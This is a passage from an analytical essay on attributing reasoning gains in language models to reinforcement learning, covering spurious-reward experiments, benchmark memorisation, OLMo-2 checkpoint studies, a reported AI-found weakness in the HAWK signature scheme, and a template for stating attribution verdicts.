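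*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) explains when each result occurs. The researchers pre-trained small models from scratch on artificial problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. When they applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what pre-training had covered, pass@128 on longer problems rose by up to 42%. Standard benchmarks resemble the first case, because pre-training already covers a lot of school mathematics.

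The dispute continues partly because people read the same numbers differently. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised success on the first try from 58.0% to 61.3%, and success within 256 tries from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as evidence of sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. But by Yue and colleagues' test, a rise at 256 tries is evidence against sharpening. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) calls the question unsettled, and finds that hard problems do the most to extend what a model can solve.

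Sharpening would still be very valuable. Someone asking a model for medical advice can't pick out the one good answer in 256, so a model that gives it on the first try is far more useful. But in mathematics, when a computer can check the proofs, a base model with enough tries can compete with the sharpened model, so an analyst should include it in the comparison.

### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the rewards don't favor correct answers, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from teaching the model which answers are right. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had built for mathematics. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, by 24.1 when they rewarded only wrong answers, and by 21.4 when they assigned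 rewards at random.

An analyst who saw only the normal experiment would have credited all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers. The random-reward run is a kind of ablation that keeps the training procedure but removes the information about which answers are correct. Taken at face value, it implies that only 7.7 points came from that information.

The starting score of 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured before training turned out to be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several papers of this kind had understated their baselines, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat an improvement that needs no training, such as putting worked examples in the prompt. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed baseline as 64.3%, and Chen and colleagues later measured 64.5%, using a lenient rule for finding the answer in the text. From 64.3%,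 correct rewards add 14.2 points and random ones add 6.5, so random rewards achieve less than half of the normal gain, compared with almost three quarters when the baseline is 49.4%.

Shao and colleagues argue that rewards assigned by coin toss can improve a model because the training method limits each update in a way that favours whatever the model already tends to do. The method samples several answers to a problem, makes those with above-average rewards more likely, and caps how far each update can change the probability of a word. If the cap is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its cap of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1.

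Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing computer code, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with meaningless rewards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, against 28.0% of the others. If those two rates had stayed the same, the change in habit would have raised the score by

$$(0.90-0.65)\times(60.9-28.0)\approx 8\ \text{points}.$$

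This is close to the 6.5 points left after correcting the baseline, but the match may be a coincidence, since the model probably used code more often on problems suited to code.

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from such rewards. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new training method on several families, because a large gain on Qwen may be weak evidence about the method.

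### The base model's data as a rival cause

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen responded so differently because it had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark released after Qwen, it reproduced none of the missing text exactly. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model recall memorised answers.

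Memorisation is probably part of the explanation but can't be all of it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2, whose developers published copies saved at many points during its training. The copies have the same design and number of parameters, so they differ only in the text they were trained on. Mao and colleagues gave each copy the same reinforcement learning on newly made arithmetic problems.

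A copy that had read 34 billion tokens gained 0.4 points from correct rewards. A copy that had read 3,896 billion tokens started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 points from random ones. The developers then began *mid-training*, a later stage with selected, task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards produced an average gain of 26.8 points. This average is shaky because it came from four successful runs out of eight, and random rewards helped little or did harm for most later copies.

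The result for correct rewards is much firmer, and it shows why earlier training data is an alternative explanation for a jump. The effect of the same technique ranged from almost nothing to nearly 80 points. A low starting score does not predict how large the effect will be. Mao and colleagues found two copies that both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' small models, reinforcement learning failed to carry a skill over to a new kind of story problem unless such problems had made up about 1% of the pre-training data.

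A company that introduces reinforcement learning may, in the same release, prepare the model for it by adding mathematical text to the earlier training. Outsiders would see one jump and credit reinforcement learning, because it has the newer name. The added text wouldn't have produced the jump alone either, since the second OLMo-2 copy scored only 2.5% before reinforcement learning. As with compute and the transformer, much of the gain comes from combining the two.

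### A mathematical attack from 2026

The same checks apply to a discovery. In July 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in the mathematics behind HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the weakness, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published.

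Anthropic's account, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, names the model and reports that it worked with one researcher, and that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Most AI developers disclose less. These details rule out a large team as the explanation and support a fairly strong claim about the whole system: one researcher with this model and this budget could find something that two years of review had missed.

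It does not show how much the researcher or reinforcement learning contributed. A single person can supply the decisive idea or just keep the work going. Testing the contribution of reinforcement learning would require giving an earlier model, or the same model before its reasoning training, the same researcher and the same $100,000. Run-time compute is a serious alternative explanation, because the bill comes to almost $1,700 an hour and the reviewers may never have spent that much concentrated effort on this one scheme.

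The two years of review are also weak evidence of how long the attack would otherwise have taken to find. If reviewers had an even chance of finding it each year, there would be a one-in-four chance that they missed it for two years.

### Stating a verdict

An attribution made from outside is easier to check if it always comes in the same form. The analyst states the claim narrowly enough to be wrong, then names the comparison behind it and what that comparison held fixed. The technique's share should be a range, with the rule for dividing credit attached. The last two entries are the strongest rival cause and a finding that would overturn the verdict. For reasoning models, the Claude pair gives the best-documented case:

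| Part of the verdict | Reasoning models |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers caused a substantial part of the rise in mathematics and science scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Comparison | The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several thinking budgets, on three benchmarks |
| Held fixed | The questions and, by reading from a fitted line, the length of the answers; not the training data or any other change between the releases |
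| Technique's share | 8% to 69% of the points gained, by Shapley value, depending on the benchmark and on how well the older model could have used longer thinking |
| Strongest rival cause | Mathematical and scientific text added before or alongside the reinforcement learning |
| Finding that would overturn it | The older model, trained further on the same new text but without rewards, matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet at every thinking budget |

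The range is wide, but it still rules out two popular opinions. Most of the gain appeared only with longer answers, so reinforcement learning did not make the model that much better without using more computation per answer. The trained model also scored higher on all three benchmarks at equal length, so longer thinking does not explain the whole gain, provided that nothing else changed between the releases.

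Outsiders can narrow the range by prompting an older model to reason at much greater length, which would fill the missing cell. They can't run the experiment in the last row, because it needs Anthropic's text and the older model's parameters. Ord says that people inside the leading companies could easily separate the effects of training and thinking.
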